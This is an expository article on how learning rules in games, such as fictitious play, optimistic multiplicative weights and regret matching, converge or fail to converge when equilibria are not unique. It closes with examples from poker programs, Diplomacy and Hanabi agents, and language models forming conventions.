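Many players arrive at their strategies by playing a game repeatedly and adjusting to past results, without ever choosing an equilibrium. Programs that solve large games such as poker work in a similar way, playing against themselves for many rounds while each side updates its strategy by a fixed rule. If a zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, such a process can settle only there, and many proofs that it does settle have assumed uniqueness.

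### Average strategies

Many of these rules limit regret. A player's regret is how much more the player would have earned over all rounds so far by always playing the best single action. A no-regret rule makes regret per round tend to zero whatever the opponent does.

When both players of a two-player zero-sum game use no-regret rules, their average strategies approach equilibrium. Suppose each player's regret per round is at most e, and player 1 earns an average of c per round. Then every row earns at most c + e against player 2's average strategy, and player 1's average strategy earns at least c − e against every column. The duality gap of the two average strategies, the total that the players could gain by each deviating alone, is therefore at most 2e.

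If the game has only one equilibrium, the averages must converge to it, as Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence*. If the game has several equilibria, the averages approach the set of equilibria but may keep moving within it.

In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, each player chooses a best reply to how often the opponent has played each action so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' action frequencies approach the set of equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game. Moon studies a game in which player 1 picks one of two rows and player 2 picks one of three columns. The first column pays player 1 one unit for the first row only, the second pays one unit for the second row only, and the third always pays 1/4. In equilibrium, player 2 always picks the third column, and player 1 can play the first row with any probability from 1/4 to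 3/4.

While player 1 has played the first row in between 1/4 and 3/4 of past rounds, player 2's best reply is the third column. Both rows give player 1 the same payoff against that column, so player 1 keeps playing whichever row has done better against player 2's past play. Once the first row's share passes 3/4, player 2 briefly switches to the second column, the second row becomes player 1's better reply, and the share starts to fall. If that happens at round 100, the share reaches 1/4 at about round 300 and returns to 3/4 at about round 900. Each swing lasts twice as long as all the play before it, so the share never settles.

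Moon proves that no rule for breaking ties between best replies can prevent this in a whole class of zero-sum games. The theorem assumes that:

- neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other strategy always beats;
- player 1's optimal strategies have positive measure within the simplex, and all of them use every action;
- player 1's starting frequencies are not already optimal, which is always true for a player who starts with no record.

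Under these conditions player 1's frequencies cannot converge to any point. In other games with several equilibria, the outcome can depend on how players break ties. If player 1 has two identical rows, always breaking ties in favor of the first leads to a pure strategy, while breaking them at random leads to an even split between the two. In a game where the optimal strategies form only a line segment in a triangle, some of Moon's simulations seemed to settle and others kept drifting.

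A player who waits for their own frequencies to stop changing before concluding they have learned an equilibrium could therefore wait forever. The set of games in Moon's theorem has measure zero, but a rule that lets one player end the game for a fixed payment can produce such a game.

### The latest strategies

The players' current strategies may not converge even when the averages do. Suppose player 1 picks a number a, player 2 picks a number b, and player 2 pays player 1 the product ab. The only equilibrium is a = b = 0. In each round, both players simultaneously take a small step in the direction that improves their own payoff. With a step size of 0.1, a rises by 0.1·b and b falls by 0.1·a. The pair (a, b) spirals away from the equilibrium, and its squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% per round.

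Optimistic rules correct this by estimating the next payoffs as twice the latest payoffs minus those of the round before. With the same step size, the squared distance soon starts to shrink by about 1% per round.

Multiplicative weights is a standard learning rule for games with finitely many actions. It multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In zero-sum games, the plain version drifts towards the edge of the simplex, while the optimistic version converges (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026, *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*).

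Daskalakis and Panageas were the first to prove that convergence, assuming the equilibrium is unique. They showed that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium, a measure of how much two distributions differ, falls in every round until the strategies are close to it. The update then becomes a contraction, meaning that it brings nearby strategies closer together. This is impossible if there is a continuum of equilibria, because the update leaves every equilibrium fixed, so two neighbouring ones never get closer.

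Daskalakis and Panageas defended the assumption of a unique equilibrium by pointing out that zero-sum games with several equilibria have measure zero. That is correct when payoff tables are unrestricted, but their theorem doesn't cover games such as Kuhn poker, whose rules produce several equilibria.

### Removing the assumption

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence, but they still assumed a unique equilibrium. They removed this assumption for optimistic gradient descent-ascent, in which each player takes a step in the direction of higher payoffs and then returns to the nearest mixed strategy. They measured the distance to the nearest equilibrium instead of to one fixed equilibrium.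 In a matrix game, when the players' strategies are not an equilibrium, at least one player can gain by deviating, and the gain is at least proportional to the distance from the set of equilibria. This makes the strategies converge to that set at a linear rate.

Other researchers proved that optimistic multiplicative weights also converges without assuming a unique equilibrium, but gave no rate. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) still lists a unique equilibrium as a condition for the algorithm's linear convergence rate.

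The remaining question was whether strategies that approach a set of equilibria also converge to one of them. It matters for regret matching, a family of rules in which a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret. Programs that use such rules to play two-player zero-sum games include Cepheus, which nearly solved a form of poker in 2015; Libratus, which beat professionals at another form in 2017; and Obscuro, a superhuman program for a version of chess in which players see only part of the board.

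Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, proved that two regret matching rules converge to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game, even if the game has several, when the players update in turn. The poker programs Cepheus and Libratus also use alternating updates. For one of the two rules, Nguyen and colleagues give a game in which alternating updates lead to an equilibrium, while simultaneous updates from the same start leave a duality gap that never vanishes.

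In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, Li and Huang (2026) proved the same kind of result for a rule with simultaneous updates. Its step size is the inverse of the regret vector's size. That size never falls and has a finite limit, so the step size also converges. They adapted an argument from Nguyen and colleagues to show that the strategies can't drift along the set of equilibria forever.

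Uniqueness now matters mainly for speed. Li and Huang's formula for a linear rate applies only near a unique equilibrium, and only if the final step size is small enough. They could measure the limit in 184 of 216 random games, and all 184 met the condition. The predicted and measured rates matched closely, with a median ratio of 1.000. When a game has several equilibria, neither paper gives a way to tell in advance which one the players will reach.

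### Slow learning near an exceptional game

Generic uniqueness guarantees a single equilibrium for almost every game, but it doesn't guarantee that players will find it quickly. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, use a 2 × 2 game to show this. In this instance of it, player 1 pays player 2 these amounts:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
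|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 |

In the only equilibrium, player 1 plays row 1 with probability 0.990 and player 2 plays column 1 with probability 0.495. If the 0.51 were 0.5, player 1 would always play row 1, and player 2 could play column 1 with any probability up to one half.

Suppose both players start with even odds and use optimistic multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1. A continuous-time approximation gives the following course of play:

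1. Column 2 initially earns player 2 about 0.5 more per round, so player 2 moves towards it, and player 1 moves towards row 1. Player 2's probability of column 1 falls to about 7%.
2. Once player 1 almost always plays row 1, column 1 is better for player 2, but only by 0.01 per round. Player 2 needs about 2,500 rounds to get back to 49.5%.
3. During those rounds, row 1 builds up a large lead over row 2 in player 1's record. Player 1 needs about 2,500 more rounds to undo it. Meanwhile player 2 overshoots, and plays column 1 about 92% of the time.

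After about 5,000 rounds, player 1 could still save about 0.43 per round by switching to row 2. If the payoff of 0.51 were 0.501, it would take about ten times as many rounds to reach this point.

Cai and colleagues proved that for every small enough d, replacing 0.51 by 0.5 + d gives a game in which the duality gap is still above a fixed constant after a number of rounds proportional to 1/d. Any guarantee for the latest strategies under this rule must therefore depend on more than the game's size and payoff range. The same is true of several related rules that weight all past payoffs equally. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent starts each step from the current strategy, so a long run of one-sided results has a less lasting effect on it. After T rounds its duality gap is at most a constant divided by √T, and the constant depends only on the game's size and payoff range.

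Player 1's probability of only 0.01 on row 2 is a sign that convergence may be slow here, but the margin is not. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the number of rounds optimistic multiplicative weights needs can grow exponentially with the inverse of the smallest equilibrium probability, and that this dependence can't be improved in general. They also ran the rule for 1,500 rounds on two 2 × 2 games. It converged much more slowly when the equilibrium probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 than when both were 0.5.

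When convergence is slow, players can still reach nearly optimal strategies long before they get close to the equilibrium. In 2 × 2 games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the smallest duality gap in the first T rounds shrinks roughly like 1/√T, however small the equilibrium probabilities are. In some of these games, the strategies stay far from the equilibrium throughout those rounds. As with a tiny margin, slow convergence matters more for predicting what the players will do than for advising them how to play.

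Learning is slow under Li and Huang's rule when the payoff table of the used actions, after subtracting the value, has a small non-zero singular value. If that singular value reaches zero, the table's rank drops, and the dimension formula of Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley then gives a continuum of optimal strategies.

### Learning the payoffs at the same time

Abe and colleagues study a harder problem than those above, in which a learner sees only a noisy payoff for the pair of actions played, not how every action would have done. Their method, Thompson sampling, first tries every pair once. In each later round, it draws a random payoff table that is plausible given the data, computes an equilibrium of that table, plays it, and updates the estimate for the pair that came up.

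If the true game has a unique equilibrium, the expected duality gap summed over T rounds grows no faster than √T, and no faster than log T if the equilibrium is pure. For mixed equilibria, Abe and colleagues also find the exact factor in front of √T, which depends only on the equilibrium strategies and the noise. In matching pennies with a noise level of 0.2, the factor is about 0.9, so the gaps add up to about 285 after 100,000 rounds, or less than 0.003 per round on average.

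The proof uses uniqueness to ensure that the learner keeps collecting useful data. By the error tolerance described earlier, sampled tables close enough to the true one leave the supports unchanged, so the learner keeps playing and observing every pair of actions in them. When the game has several equilibria, a small sampling error can change the supports, and Abe and colleagues leave this case open. In the one such game they tested, Thompson sampling had a smaller total gap than the two other methods they tried. They also report that a 2026 variant that deliberately keeps exploring allows several equilibria, with a weaker bound of order T^(3/4).

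The guarantee also requires a single learner to choose both players' strategies from the same sampled table. An independent opponent can prevent a Thompson sampler from learning the payoffs, and the sampler's losses can then grow in proportion to T.

### Pairwise zero-sum contests

In a zero-sum polymatrix game, the average strategies of no-regret players also approach the set of Nash equilibria, which for almost all payoffs is a single point. This convergence follows from the earlier result that, in these games, the players' marginal strategies in any coarse correlated equilibrium together form a Nash equilibrium.

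Bailey studies the exceptional games that have a continuum of equilibria, in a setting where strategies can be any real numbers. Under continuous gradient descent, all players constantly adjust their strategies in the direction that raises their own payoffs. Bailey proves that the average of their strategies over time converges to the equilibrium nearest the starting point.

Let x be the vector of all the players' numbers, x* any equilibrium, and A the matrix of all the contests. The velocity of x is A(x − x*). Because A is skew-symmetric, this velocity is always perpendicular to the line from x* to x, so the distance from x to every equilibrium stays constant. When the equilibria lie on a line, x must therefore stay in a plane perpendicular to that line, or in a higher-dimensional space when there are more players. That plane or space contains only one equilibrium on the line, the one nearest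 to the starting point.

Because the strategies stay at a fixed distance from x*, they never end up far from where they started. Their average velocity over a long time is therefore close to zero, so their average position is close to an equilibrium. The average position can only approach the equilibrium in the plane.

In the cycle game, where three players each choose A or B, every profile with p₁ = p₂ = p₃ is an equilibrium. The three probabilities change at rates p₂ − p₃, p₃ − p₁ and p₁ − p₂. These rates add up to zero, so the sum of the probabilities never changes. If the players start at (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), they circle forever around (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), which is their long-run average. If they start at (0.5, 0.2, 0.2), the average is (0.3, 0.3, 0.3).

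Both circles stay between 0 and 1, so Bailey's theorem holds here even though the numbers are probabilities. From (1, 0.5, 0) the circle would leave that range, and the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem restores a single prediction only for an observer who knows where the players started. It also assumes that players adjust continuously. In discrete steps, simultaneous gradient descent spirals outwards, as in the game with payoff ab, although Bailey expects results similar to the theorem for players who update in turn.

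### When interests are not opposed

In general-sum games, the same no-regret rules guarantee only that the players' average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, as *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes. This set can be much larger than the set of Nash equilibria. In Moulin and Vial's game, it includes a mediator's plan that gives both players a higher payoff than the only Nash equilibrium does. A no-regret guarantee alone doesn't determine whether the players' long-run behaviour will resemble that plan or the Nash equilibrium.

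Fictitious play still converges in some of these games. Moon's list includes games with identical payoffs, potential games and nondegenerate games in which one player has two actions. Lloyd Shapley showed in the 1960s that fictitious play can fail to converge in a 3 × 3 game. That game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose uniformly at random, but play cycles through six outcomes in longer and longer runs.

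Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2003) called a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. They proved that when players adjust continuously and deterministically according to their current strategies, no uncoupled rule always leads to a Nash equilibrium. Their proof uses families of games that each have exactly one equilibrium, so the result holds even when the equilibrium is unique. Uncoupled rules that randomise can get close to Nash equilibria, essentially by searching at random until no player wants to change strategy, but the search can take very long.

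Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) dropped the condition that rules be uncoupled. They found games in which no continuous rule for moving from one profile to the next converges to Nash equilibria from every starting point. Those games are degenerate and therefore exceptional, but Milionis and colleagues also proved a version for approximate equilibria, with a small enough tolerance, that holds for a set of games with positive measure.

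In coordination games, simple rules usually reach an equilibrium, and which one they reach depends on the starting point. Suppose both players in the first section's coordination game adjust their probabilities of the first action, p and q, by continuous gradient ascent. They reach the better equilibrium if p + q starts above 2/3 and the worse one if it starts below. If all starting points are equally likely, 78% lead to the better equilibrium. In the stag hunt, p + q must start above 3/2 for the hunters to end up hunting stag, which is true of 12.5% of starting points. The rest lead to both hunting hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium.

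### What trained systems do

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. It used a form of regret minimisation with no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, and Brown and Sandholm argued that an equilibrium might not be worth playing with six players anyway. In their example, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from everyone else. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but players who each follow a different one may end up next to each other. Pluribus's success is evidence that learning can produce strong play in a particular game with many players, but it doesn't show which equilibrium, if any, the program found.

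The evidence for multiple equilibria is clearer in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Anton Bakhtin, David Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent without human data for the version in which players can't talk. Their method produced superhuman play in a two-player zero-sum variant. In the seven-player game, the agent played in a way that was incompatible with agents trained on human games, which the researchers took as strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria.

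The same problem is more severe when agents must cooperate. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues studied Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Agents trained with one method scored about 24 with their training partners, but under 3 on average with partners from separate runs of the same method. The agents in each run had settled on their own conventions for what a hint means. Scores with new partners rose sharply when the training stopped agents from relying on arbitrary labels, such as which colour is which.

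Two 2025 studies tested language models in games with several equilibria. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Elif Akata, Eric Schulz and colleagues had models play two-action games for ten rounds. In one game, the two players want to make the same choice but prefer different ones, so people often take turns. GPT-4, a model from 2023, kept choosing its own preferred option even when its opponent alternated in a simple pattern. It coordinated better when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing.

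In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random within a group of 24. Each agent picked a name from a list, gaining points if its partner picked the same one and losing points otherwise. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, but the group soon agreed on one name. Agreement on any name was an equally good equilibrium, so the choice came from the models and the history of their encounters. Some groups settled on certain names much more often than on others, even when single agents had shown no preference at the start. A small group of agents committed to a different name could also move everyone to it.
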